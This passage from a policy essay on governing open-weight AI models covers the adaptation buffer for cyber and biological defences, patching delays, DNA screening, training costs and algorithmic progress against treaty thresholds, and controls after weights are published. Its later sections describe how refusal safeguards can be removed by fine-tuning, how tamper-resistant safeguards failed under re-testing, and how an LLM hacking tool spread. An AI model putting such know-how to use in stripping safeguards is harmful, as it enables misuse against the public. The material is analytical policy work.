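She proposes instead to use what she calls the adaptation buffer, the time between when an ability first appears in a frontier model and when it spreads to everyone. During that time, defenders know roughly what is coming. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already urged governments to pay more attention to this kind of preparation, alongside limits on the models themselves. Toner's examples include training the operators of critical infrastructure, building better security tools, screening DNA orders and stockpiling protective equipment.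 She would lengthen the buffer by keeping new abilities private for a while and forecasting them earlier. She doesn't claim any of this would help against an AI system that escaped human control, which is the danger the MIRI draft addresses.

If the next dangerous ability spreads as quickly as earlier ones did, the open-weight lag of roughly four to seven months is a fair estimate of the time defenders have to prepare for cyberattacks that use it. In practice they get less, because they rarely start on the first day. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, compare this buffer to a Covid-19 lockdown. China kept the virus out for about two years, but its vaccines were weaker than the Western mRNA ones and too few elderly people took them, and many died when the restrictions ended.

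### How fast software gets fixed

Anthropic ran the first large trial of the buffer. In April 2026 it decided not to release its Mythos Preview model to the public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Instead, it gave access to about 50 partners, including companies that maintain important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by late May Anthropic and its partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws. Anthropic also searched for flaws in over 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers.

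Fixing the flaws took much longer than finding them. Serious flaws in open-source projects took an average of two weeks to patch, and by 22 May maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious ones that Anthropic had reported. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws of all severities and knew of patches for 629, or about 12%. Nearly seven months had passed since the project began, which was almost all of AISI's estimated lag.

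The 12% probably makes the maintainers look slower than they are. Anthropic had sent some of the reports only days earlier, and 3,225 of them had gone out without an independent check and may include false alarms. Anthropic can also miss a fix that a project doesn't announce. On the other hand, its models had produced 37,966 possible flaws, and outside firms had reviewed only 6,376 of them.

Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, criticises Anthropic's figures. He found that after almost five months, the company's dashboard showed 421 patched flaws, while its detailed ledger listed 202. He also found that Claude had rated 91.5% of a group of flaws as high or critical in severity, while the maintainers gave only 51.3% of them those ratings. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about security flaws. If he is right about severity, the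 backlog is less alarming than its size suggests.

Companies that fix their own code can move much faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched a security tool for business customers, those customers used it to patch over 2,100 flaws. This suggests that much of the delay in fixing open-source software comes from a shortage of people to check and repair it. Governments could pay for more people to do this work.

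A patch protects only the organisations that install it. Verizon, the American telecoms company, studied more than 13,000 organisations in 2025 and found that the median time to patch a flaw fully had risen from 32 days to 43. The organisations had fully patched only 26% of the flaws on a US government list of flaws attackers are known to use, down from 38% a year earlier, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year*. The data predate the surge in AI-assisted searches for flaws, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), so the organisations were already falling behind before it began.

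For a single flaw, the buffer looks long enough:

14 days to write the patch + 43 days to install it = 57 days

But publishing a patch also shows attackers where the flaw is. A model like GLM-5.3 can work backwards from the fix to an attack, which makes the 43 days of installation the most dangerous part. A longer buffer doesn't help, because each new patch reveals another flaw that attackers can try to exploit before the patch is installed. Automatic updates would help, although a faulty one can do damage of its own, as in 2024, when a bad update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted airports around the world.

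Attackers also find flaws that nobody has patched. Mandiant, Google's security firm, measures the average time between the release of a patch and the first attack on the flaw. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that this time fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus one day in 2024. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) puts it at about minus seven days for 2025, so attacks began, on average, about a week before the patch came out. The measure covers only flaws that attackers used, and most flaws are never attacked. Still, quick patching can't protect anyone from a flaw that only the attacker knows about. Defenders have to find it first, and early access to the best models gives them a chance to do so.

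### Screening DNA orders

Many projects with dangerous viruses would require buying synthetic DNA, so the companies that make it can serve as a physical checkpoint. They can compare each order with the genes of known pathogens and check who the customer is. This screening works the same way whether the customer got advice from a closed model, an open-weight model or a textbook.

It is hard to establish how many DNA orders companies screen. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, promise to screen, and by the group's own longstanding estimate they hold about 80% of the market. But a promise to screen doesn't guarantee good screening. In a test that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described in 2024, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI led to American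 screening rules, but these covered only purchases made with federal research money, and President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a large randomised trial that tested how much AI helped beginners with the laboratory work itself. Researchers gave 153 novices a series of tasks that are steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. Of these novices, 77 could use language models and 76 had only the internet. The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with language models did so (5.2%), as did five without (6.6%).

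The trial therefore found no sign that the models helped novices finish the whole sequence, but so few people succeeded that it could easily have missed a real effect. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which is compatible with anything from cutting a novice's chances by three-quarters to more than doubling them. There were hints that the models helped with single steps. Among people who stayed for the full study, 80% of those with language models succeeded in growing cells, compared with 63% of the others. That comparison is less reliable, because people who stay to the end may differ from those who leave.

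The participants used models from mid-2025, and open-weight models had roughly reached that level by early 2026. The trial is reasonable evidence that such models did not give beginners a virologist's skills. It provides little evidence about the stronger models now downloadable, or about how much a trained biologist could gain from them.

### Which defences fit into the buffer

The table compares each defence with a buffer of four to seven months. Published estimates of the lag cover general ability and cyberattacks, not biology, so the buffer for biology could be shorter or longer.

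| Defence | Time needed | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Patching one serious flaw in open-source software | About two weeks | Yes |
| Installing a patch | 43 days at the median | Usually, but many organisations never finish |
| Patching everything Anthropic had reported | About 12% done after nearly seven months | No |
| Making DNA companies screen every order | Probably a year or more if it takes a new law | Only if the law comes first |
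| Developing a vaccine | Just under 11 months for the first widely used Covid-19 vaccine in the West | No |

Governments can shorten most of these times by starting before anyone has demonstrated the dangerous ability. A screening law passed this year would protect against next year's models, and a factory kept ready for a new vaccine saves months of construction.

### Defences a treaty could require

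DNA screening would suit a treaty well because it puts the duty on a small number of suppliers. Each member could require every company on its territory to check orders and customers, keep records and tell other suppliers when it refuses someone. Sharing refusals would make it harder to split a suspicious order between companies. Makers of desktop machines that produce DNA in the buyer's own laboratory would need to build in similar checks. Suppliers in countries outside the treaty could still sell to anyone, but members could ban imports from companies that didn't screen. Resolution 1540 already requires every state to control materials related to biological weapons, so governments would be adding detail to an accepted duty.

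Software defences are harder to require by treaty. A treaty could oblige members to make commercial software companies supply fixes quickly, and to make water companies and hospitals install them by a deadline. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, already places similar duties on manufacturers. But no law can sensibly order a volunteer to repair an open-source program in two weeks, so the treaty would have to provide money for that work.

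Money alone may not be enough for the weakest organisations. Ee and Kraprayoon point out that hospitals and utilities often lack people who can fit a new security tool into old systems without interrupting the service. They propose a government programme that would decide which organisations need help first, turn the best models into tools they can use, and send engineers to install them. One American agency is already spending more than $40 million on tools meant to find and patch flaws in hospital systems automatically.

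Members could also promise to warn each other as soon as tests by one of their companies reveal a new dangerous ability, so that every country's buffer starts on the same day. Most of Anthropic's first partners were large American firms, so defenders elsewhere had to wait. The United States would be very unlikely to give China access to a model as capable as Mythos, but it could share the flaws the model finds in software that both countries use. Such help could be part of what poorer states receive in return for accepting rules on open weights.

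### Attacks that come too soon

Critics object that some attacks will arrive before any defence is ready. Toner accepts much of this. Someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, leaving no buffer. Several new threats could also arrive at once. If AI advances that quickly, she writes, "I don't particularly like our chances." The buffer after Mythos Preview existed because one company chose not to release its model. Lawfare adds that other laboratories often match a breakthrough within months and are not obliged to be as careful as the first one.

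Supporters of the middle view can reply that rules on large releases are meant for these cases. If there is no defence against something a model can do, the large laboratories would have to keep its weights private until there is one, however long that takes. Some protections also work without advance knowledge of the attack. Anthropic recommends measures such as multi-factor authentication and comprehensive logs because they don't depend on any one patch arriving in time, and stockpiled masks would be useful against almost any respiratory virus.

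This reply holds only while large laboratories are the only ones able to build the model. As training gets cheaper, smaller groups will eventually be able to build it too. If that takes two or three years, governments have a realistic chance of making DNA screening compulsory or funding the maintenance of open-source software, but they may not have time to replace the old control systems in a country's waterworks.

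Even people who oppose any rules on release have reason to support building defences. Lawfare has argued that if a dangerous open model appears and civilian agencies have no tests, standards or defences ready, heavy-handed restrictions may be the only option left. National security agencies would probably design them, and those agencies have little sympathy for open-source software.

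## How many groups can train a dangerous model

Rules for large developers work as long as nobody else can build a dangerous model. If building one costs $100 million, inspectors have to monitor a few dozen companies. At $10,000, millions of people could afford it, and no inspectorate could monitor them all.

The cost of making a model depends on the method. A group can train a model from scratch, fine-tune a published one, distil a stronger one, or pool chips with other people over the internet. The table gives examples from the developers' own reports.

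| Route | Model | Chips and time | Cost of computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | DeepSeek-V3 | 2,048 H800s for about two months | $5.6 million |
| Fine-tuning | DeepSeek-R1, made from V3 | 512 H800s for about 12 days | $294,000 |
| Fine-tuning | DeepSWE, made from Alibaba's Qwen3-32B | 64 H100s for six days | About $18,000 |
| Distillation | s1, made from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B | 16 H100s for 26 minutes | About $14 |
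| Pooled chips | Pluralis-8B | 330 contributors' machines for 40 days | Shared among contributors |

The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, and the table uses the same price for the H100s. None of the figures includes salaries.

### Training from scratch

DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 37 billion of the model's parameters for each token. By the six-times rule, the run took

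6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

so DeepSeek paid about $1.7 million for every 10²⁴ FLOP. At that price, the final training run would have cost Moonshot about $10 million for Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI about $110 million for GPT-5, if Epoch AI's estimates of their computing are right. Newer chips do more work per dollar, so the true figures may be lower.

DeepSeek said its figure for the final run left out the cost of earlier research and experiments. A team also needs experience, because training can go wrong in ways that a published recipe doesn't prevent. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using methods from different years. Their version of GPT-3 became unstable on one dataset, even though OpenAI had described the original six years earlier. Many companies, universities and government agencies could afford $6 million, but far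 fewer employ people who have kept 2,000 chips working on one model for two months.

### Building on someone else's model

Fine-tuning costs much less than training a model from scratch. DeepSeek spent $294,000, about a twentieth of what V3 had cost, to turn V3 into R1, which reasons at length before it answers. DeepSeek had already published V3's weights, so another group with the same budget and the right method could have attempted the same thing.

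The company Together AI and the research project Agentica made DeepSWE by having Qwen3-32B attempt thousands of programming tasks and rewarding it when its changes passed the tests. This raised its success rate on a standard set of software repairs from 23% to 42%. Smaller changes cost almost nothing. At DeepSeek's price, the ten-person group in the earlier example would pay about $15 to fine-tune a model on 50 million tokens.

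Distillation can take even fewer resources. In the R1 paper, DeepSeek compared two ways of improving a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model solved 47% of the problems in a hard mathematics competition after training by the trial-and-error method used for R1, and 73% after training on about 800,000 examples produced with R1's help. The second score was close to R1's 80%. A few weeks later, a team led by researchers at Stanford made s1 using only 1,000 worked answers from one of Google's Gemini models. On the same competition, s1 beat OpenAI's o1-preview, which had been a leading model only four months earlier. The team used 16 H100s, the most that the MIRI draft would let anyone keep undeclared.

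A developer of closed models can ban customers who copy its models' answers on a large scale, but 1,000 questions would hardly stand out among a normal customer's requests. If a group trains on an open-weight model's answers instead, the developer can't block it, because the group can run the model privately.

These groups save money because another developer has already paid to train the base model. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-32B on 18 trillion tokens, using about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly more than DeepSeek used for V3. Without that model, the s1 team would have needed millions of dollars instead of $14. Distillation also needs a teacher model that already has the desired ability. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that distillation lets a developer reach a known level of ability with less computing, but not a higher one. The number of groups that can fine-tune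 or distil is practically unlimited, but what they can achieve depends on the models that larger developers have published or sell access to.

### Pooling chips over the internet

A group without enough chips could combine its own with other people's. Chips that train a model together must keep their copies of it synchronised, and in a data centre they normally exchange updates every few seconds. Internet connections are much slower. A model with 72 billion parameters takes up 144 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and sending that much data over a one-gigabit connection takes 19 minutes. Internet projects therefore let each site work alone for many steps and then share a compressed summary of what changed.

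*Covenant-72B* (2026) describes the largest result so far, a 72-billion-parameter model trained by participants who needed nobody's permission to join. An earlier project, INTELLECT-1, trained a 10-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens and admitted only approved participants. If Covenant-72B also used about a trillion tokens, its training took roughly 4 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a hundredth of the estimate for GPT-5. Its developers found that it scored competitively with models trained at similar scale in single data centres, but they acknowledge that differences in data and methods make the comparison inexact.

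Consumer hardware can also do the work, though slowly. *Agora* (2026) reports on Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters trained on 500 billion tokens, mostly by consumer graphics cards whose owners could join or leave at any time. By the six-times rule, the run took about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP, which is above the level at which the MIRI draft would require approval. Spread over 40 days, this comes to

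(2.6 × 10²²) ÷ (40 × 86,400) ≈ 7.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second

or about what 19 H100s deliver at 40% utilisation. A gang that wanted this much computing could rent it for some $44,000, which would be easier than recruiting 330 strangers. Pooling would become more attractive to a gang if a treaty made chips hard to rent.

Projects of this kind are growing quickly from a small base. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) put them at about a thousandth of the size of frontier training runs, but found that they had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the frontier. At those rates they would catch up in about five years:

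ln(1,000) ÷ ln(20 ÷ 5) ≈ 5

Growth rates this high rarely last once a project needs tens of thousands of chips instead of hundreds, so five years is probably too short.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes community projects from large companies that link several of their own sites. The companies hardly add to the number of actors. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a possible 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites, each of which would be hard to hide because it would use as much electricity as a large factory. Community projects are also easy to notice, since they have to advertise for participants, but a government may have trouble deciding whom to license. *Agora*, for example, describes a system in which no single body owns or directs the machines.

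A state could secretly use the same methods to cheat. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that several clusters of perhaps 5,000 chips each could together carry out a prohibited training run. They conclude that inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centres, and that tracking chips is more reliable than searching for secret buildings.

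### How a threshold loses force

A short formula shows how quickly a fixed limit on computing weakens as training gets more efficient. If developers need C₀ FLOP to reach some ability today, and efficiency improves by a factor g each year, then after t years they need

C(t) = C₀ ÷ g^t

To find when the requirement falls to some lower level C, the formula becomes

t = ln(C₀ ÷ C) ÷ ln(g)

Training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, according to Scher and colleagues. That is 400 times the 10²² FLOP threshold below which their draft treaty would leave training runs unsupervised. The next table measures time from R1's publication in January 2025. It uses three published estimates of g and bases costs on DeepSeek's price per FLOP.

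| Yearly gain (g) | Years until 10²² FLOP is enough | Approximate date | FLOP needed at the end of 2026 | Cost at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.5 | Mid-2030 | 5 × 10²³ | $840,000 |
| 6 | 3.3 | Spring 2028 | 1.3 × 10²³ | $230,000 |
| 16 | 2.2 | Early 2027 | 2 × 10²² | $35,000 |

On the fastest of these estimates, within a few months a group could train a model as good as R1 without telling anyone. On the slowest, the limit would prevent this for more than three years. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that models trained at their upper limit may be much more capable by the time a treaty takes effect.

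### Why the estimates disagree

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the lowest rate in the table. Based on more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard text-prediction tests, it found that the computing needed for a given score halved about every eight months. This is a gain of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8 times a year, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.8 to 5.3.

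Their estimate covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out the kind of later training that turned V3 into R1. The researcher Parker Whitfill has criticised the statistical model for assuming that every laboratory has equally good methods at any given time. Ho accepts in Epoch AI's essay that this assumption could have made the result very inaccurate.

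Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at 6 in a different way. They put 179 models on a single scale of ability and assumed that

ability = k × ln(FLOP) + b

where k measures how much extra computing helps and b measures the quality of the data and methods. To estimate k, they compared larger and smaller models from the same family, which share a training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the best models of each period, b rose by 0.297 a year, which gives

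e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The weakest part of the estimate is k, the rate of progress, which is based on 12 of Meta's Llama models. The Llama 2 family gives a rate of 4, and the Llama 3.1 family gives 20. The paper's overall range is 1 to 50, so its data are compatible with anything from almost no progress to extremely rapid progress.

The rate of 16 comes from *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* (Scher, 2025). Scher, the lead author of the MIRI draft, looked for the model that reached each score on a general index with the least computing, then measured how quickly that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The median rate across the index was 16 times a year, and an average using his own weights was nearly 60. At a rate of 60, R1's ability would have been reachable with 10²² FLOP by the summer of 2026. Scher didn't believe his highest figure. He expected about 20,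 with an 80% chance that the true rate was between 2 and 200.

One of his checks compares two Alibaba models. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and performed better with a tenth of the computing power. At that rate, efficiency would improve about 40-fold in a year. But comparisons of single models can mislead. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and it performed similarly with about a fifth of the computing power. Epoch AI notes that a fivefold gain every month would compound to a 244-million-fold gain in a year.

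Rohin Shah, a co-author of the *Rosetta Stone* paper, argued in the comments that if the first model to reach a score wasted computing, comparing it with a later one makes progress look faster than it was. Scher reran the analysis without the two models Shah suspected most. The average fell from 57 to 44 but the median stayed at 16, and Shah withdrew that part of his objection. He still thought the method overstated progress, because developers increasingly tune models to public tests and newer models do more computing when they answer.

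Both men then forecast how much computing it would take to match a leading DeepSeek model one year later. Scher's central guess was a twentieth of the original amount, and Shah's was about a thirteenth. Artificial Analysis, which publishes the index, has since changed its scoring method, so nobody can check the forecasts directly against its current scores.

Much of the disagreement is about what to measure. The *Rosetta Stone* paper excludes models known to be distilled, to measure improvements in training itself. Scher includes them because a developer trying to catch up will use whatever help is available. Even estimates that agree may measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three that put the halving time at six to eight months, but two concern training and the third concerns the price of running a finished model, which has fallen mainly because of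 distillation.

Treaty drafters would need an estimate like Scher's if small groups could learn from better models, and a lower one if they couldn't. Ho's best guess for all stages of training is 10, with an 80% chance that the true value is between 2 and 50.

### Why small developers may gain less

All three rates in the table assume that small training runs gain as much as large ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found evidence against this by training small models with and without the main inventions of the past decade. Most inventions saved less than half the computing, whatever the size of the run. But the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, needed about an eighth of the computing of the design it replaced to reach a modest level of performance, and about a twenty-ninth to reach a higher one.

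Experiments at small scale accounted for a total gain of less than 100-fold, while the 2024 paper had estimated 22,000-fold for the same period. Extrapolating the experimental results to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the 2023 value on the trend line for notable models, gave a gain of 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. The paper reporting these experiments concludes that new methods have helped companies with large computing budgets much more than small developers. That would help a treaty aimed mainly at small groups, but the experiments used models of at most 29 million parameters, and the results were extrapolated across several orders of magnitude.

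Patel and Han also found slower progress in small models. They combined training methods and public datasets from different years and used up to 10¹⁹ FLOP for each run. Between 2019 and 2025, newer methods and datasets together improved efficiency by only 1.57 times a year. At that rate, it would take 13 years for the compute needed to match R1 to fall to 10²² FLOP. But their test was mostly fairly easy multiple-choice questions, and they didn't study synthetic data, which developers generate with existing models.

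Better data contributed a 12-fold gain and better model design only 3.7-fold. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, had already argued that improved data explains most of what people call algorithmic progress. If so, the MIRI draft's restrictions on research would have to cover collecting and filtering text as well as developing new algorithms. A small group can download a better public dataset without understanding how its makers improved it.

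The formula must also have some limit. With 10²² FLOP, a common rule of 20 training tokens per parameter gives a model of about nine billion parameters, while R1 has 671 billion in total. A model that small may learn to solve mathematics problems as well as R1, but it probably can't store as many facts. The formula is therefore more reliable for skills such as programming than for knowledge of obscure laboratory procedures.

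### What the frontier still costs

Toner pointed out that the best models keep getting more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that the computing used to train notable models grows 4.1-fold each year. Data is a large expense too. Surge AI, which sells training data, had revenue of more than $1 billion by August 2025, and Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data and related costs.

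Frontier companies also have to find out what works at large scale. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good in small experiments and fail in large ones. A company therefore needs thousands of chips for experiments as well as for the final run. Patel and Han suggest that new model designs have been valuable mainly for keeping enormous runs stable, which a small group never needs to do and can't easily practise.

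However, training compute may matter less than it used to. Epoch AI's essay notes that models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, and suggests that better data is the likely reason. If that continues, a well-funded team with excellent data might get closer to the frontier than its number of chips would suggest. That team would still need many millions of dollars, and a licensing office could find the team.

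### Absolute and relative danger

Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can guide an amateur through making a particular virus. The danger then depends on an absolute level of ability, because the virus doesn't become harder to make when OpenAI releases a better model. The computing needed to reach that level falls by a factor of g every year, so the number of groups able to train such a model keeps growing.

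In other cases, the danger depends on how far the attacker is behind. If a bank's security team uses the best model available to find and repair its weaknesses, an attacker with last year's model may find nothing left to exploit. To stay one year behind the leader, a group has to match the leader's model of a year ago with today's methods, which takes F ÷ g FLOP, where F is what the leader used. A year after GPT-5's release, this would have been

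(6.6 × 10²⁵) ÷ 6 ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

or about $19 million, taking 6 for g. If the leaders keep using 4.1 times as much computing each year, the follower's bill will also grow 4.1-fold. On this view, the number of developers that matter stays small and may even fall, and a treaty could concentrate on a few dozen of them indefinitely.

Cyberattacks can be a relative or an absolute danger, depending on the target. The danger is relative for a bank that updates its systems every day, but absolute for a hospital running software that nobody has updated for five years, because a model that could break into it last year still can. Since many organisations never finish installing their patches, a treaty can't treat cyber risk as purely relative. Biological danger is closer to absolute, though better screening of DNA orders would raise the ability an attacker needs.

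MIRI is concerned about superintelligence, which is also an absolute level, but no model is known to have reached it. At first, only the largest developers could. If the first model to reach a dangerous level took 10²⁶ FLOP to train, or about $170 million at DeepSeek's price, the formula gives the following times for others to reach that level from scratch.

| Yearly gain (g) | Until 10²⁴ FLOP is enough (about $1.7 million) | Until 10²² FLOP is enough (about $17,000) |
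|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
| 6 | 2.6 years | 5.1 years |
| 16 | 1.7 years | 3.3 years |

At most a few dozen developers could train the model if it cost $170 million. At $1.7 million, hundreds or perhaps thousands of organisations could pay for the computing, though many would lack the skills to train it. At $17,000, the ten-person group could afford it. Cheaper chips would shorten all these times.

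The change would also affect inspection, because Baker and colleagues designed their methods for thousands of chips running for several months, and a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs far fewer chips. Inspectors would have to watch much smaller data centres or rely on cloud companies to report suspicious customers.

These times assume that nobody publishes the weights. If a laboratory did, the ten-person group would have the ability the same day. Open-weight models have recently lagged by roughly four to seven months, so waiting for a release would be much faster than training from scratch at any of the three rates. A treaty that prevented the release could therefore delay small groups by years instead of months, without inspecting them. The delay would probably be at the longer end of the range, because the rate of 16 includes progress that developers made by learning from published models.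 A rule on release would leave fewer of those models to learn from, but groups could still collect answers from a closed model if its developer sold access to it.

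## What can still be controlled after weights are published

Rules on release will not stop every dangerous model, and they come too late for models that are already public. A government may still benefit from what the developer left out of the weights. It can also regulate the platforms that distribute the weights, the owners of computers large enough to run the models, and the businesses that build on them.

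### Safeguards inside the model

Most developers train a finished model to refuse harmful requests. This changes how the model answers but leaves most of its knowledge in place, so a little further training can undo the refusals. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, and standard tests often missed the damage. Refusal training therefore restrains people who use the model as published, but not a group that wants to get around it.

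Several teams have tried to build safeguards that survive modification. In 2024 Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues described a training method called TAR and reported that its safeguards held after hundreds of steps of hostile fine-tuning, where a step is one small update of the weights. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues re-examined such methods in a paper presented in 2025 and found that small changes to the test, sometimes just a different random starting point, could make the safeguards fail. A developer therefore can't assume that safeguards that withstood a few attacks will withstand the next one.

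Leaving dangerous material out of the training data has worked better. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens. Some were trained on all the text. For others, the team first removed documents about dangerous biology, using a word list to flag suspicious ones and a classifier to decide which to drop. Filtering increased the computation by less than 1%. The models trained on filtered text did about as well as the others on ordinary tests, but little better than guessing on questions chosen to indicate knowledge of biological threats.

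The team then tried to put the knowledge back. The filtered models showed substantial resistance to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text, while earlier safeguards had given way after a few dozen steps. By the six-times rule, this attack took

6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

which one H100 could do in about nine hours, for less than $20. So the computing is no obstacle. The protection comes from the difficulty of collecting the missing text, and someone who already has a large library on the subject has less need of the model.

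Filtering has other limits. O'Brien and colleagues found that their models could still use dangerous information if someone provided it alongside the question, for example through a search tool. Kimi K3 is also about 400 times the size of those models. Larger models tend to learn more from each document, so a few dangerous documents that the filter misses may matter more.

Anthropic reported a weaker result the same month. Its filter lowered a small model's score on a test of knowledge about weapons of mass destruction from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed

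(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) ≈ one third

of what the model knew beyond chance. In December 2025 Igor Shilov and colleagues tried to make up for documents that a filter misses. They steered the unwanted knowledge into a separate set of parameters during training and then deleted those. Restoring it took seven times as many steps as with an older method of making a model forget, but their model was tiny, and they used ordinary biology as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

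In 2026 Chinese developers began to weaken their models' ability to attack computers before release. In November the journalists Ding and Anderson reported that Tencent had reduced this ability in its Hy4 model and that Moonshot had taken a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety firm Fangcun AI, told them that removing material about such attacks from training was a good balance of cost and effectiveness, but "not perfect". There is much less evidence here than for biology, because their report includes no test of whether the reductions survive further training.

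Filtering will probably also be less effective in cyber. A developer can leave out specialised facts such as the instructions for growing a particular virus. But a model that can repair a security flaw has to understand the flaw, so a developer can't remove all the offensive skill without making the model a worse programmer. Security textbooks and published exploits would give a small group plenty of material for restoring whatever skill was removed.

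Filtering dangerous knowledge out of training data protects the public only until someone publishes an equally capable model trained without the filter. If only one laboratory filters, that could happen within a few months. A treaty could extend this protection by requiring every large developer to filter before training. Foreign testers could check afterwards by downloading a copy of the model and trying to restore the missing knowledge.

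### Platforms that distribute weights

If Hugging Face removes a model, links to it stop working, and so does any program that fetches the file by name. A start-up would probably switch to something else, and someone who had only heard of the model might never find it.

When a platform removes a model, determined users will look for it elsewhere. In 2022 Hugging Face blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, a model that its maker had trained on posts from a forum known for racist abuse. By then people had downloaded it more than 1,000 times, and copies stayed available on other sites. In May 2025 Civitai, a platform for image models, banned models that imitate real people, within weeks of coming under pressure from payment companies. In July the news site 404 Media found that users had re-uploaded more than 5,000 of these models to Hugging Face. The models stayed available because Hugging Face had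 not yet acted against them.

Attack software spreads in the same way. ARTEX is a program that gives a language model the tools to break into networks. Its developer withdrew the code in October 2026 because people were misusing it, but according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*, copies still circulate, including translated versions and a commercial edition.

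Model weights are much larger files than a program like ARTEX, which slows copying a little. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.4 terabytes, so a single volunteer with a one-gigabit connection would need

(1.4 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits) ÷ 10⁹ bits a second ≈ 3.1 hours

to send one copy. But in a peer-to-peer network, everyone who has the file also passes it on. If each person sent out one copy every 3.1 hours, the number of copies would double each time. After ten doublings, or 31 hours, there would be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 copies and no central server for a government to shut down. Many home connections upload more slowly, but people can also share the pieces they have before their own download is complete.

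A public register of fingerprints, as proposed for checking releases, would help both people enforcing a ban and people evading it. A platform could use the register to block exact copies of a banned model, though not altered versions. Someone who found the model on an obscure site could use it to confirm that the file was genuine and that nobody had added malicious code.

Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face puts several of these control points under one owner. Nvidia confirmed the $12.93 billion deal in September 2026 and promised to keep the platform open, The Next Web reported. Nvidia already designs most AI chips and runs published models for others. For example, it offers Kimi K3 as a trial service under its own terms, while stating that it neither developed nor owns the model. After the purchase, the US government could regulate the largest library of models and an important host through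 a single company, which also needs export licences for its chips. But Nvidia profits from open weights, so it has a strong incentive to oppose strict rules.

The number of firms that a treaty has to reach falls only slightly. Moonshot's page for Kimi K3 also links to ModelScope, Alibaba's platform in China. Microsoft's GitHub and Google's Kaggle can distribute models too, and any developer can publish files on its own website. An agreement between the United States and China would cover all of these companies and could require them to remove a model on the same day. That would stop most casual downloads, but the companies would have to remove a popular model within hours of its release to prevent large-scale copying.

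### Machines that can run a model

A person who has the weights still needs a machine with enough memory to hold them. Moonshot's description of *Kimi K3* on Hugging Face gives it 2.8 trillion parameters, stored at four bits, or half a byte, each:

2.8 × 10¹² × 0.5 = 1.4 × 10¹² bytes = 1.4 terabytes

1,400 ÷ 80 = 17.5, so at least 18 chips of 80 gigabytes

The format also stores a scaling factor for every block of 32 numbers, which adds about 6% to the model's size. The chips need working memory for each user's text as well. i-SCOOP reports that Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips, which would suit a company with many customers.

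A single server can now run the full model. With the H100, running it nearly required a large and visible installation, but newer chips have more memory. The same page lists a Dell server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips as compatible with Kimi K3. Each chip has 288 gigabytes of memory, so the server has about 2.3 terabytes. It costs several hundred thousand dollars and uses about 14 kilowatts, less than some street chargers for electric cars. An intelligence agency would not find it from its power use, which is harder to notice than the noise of its fans.

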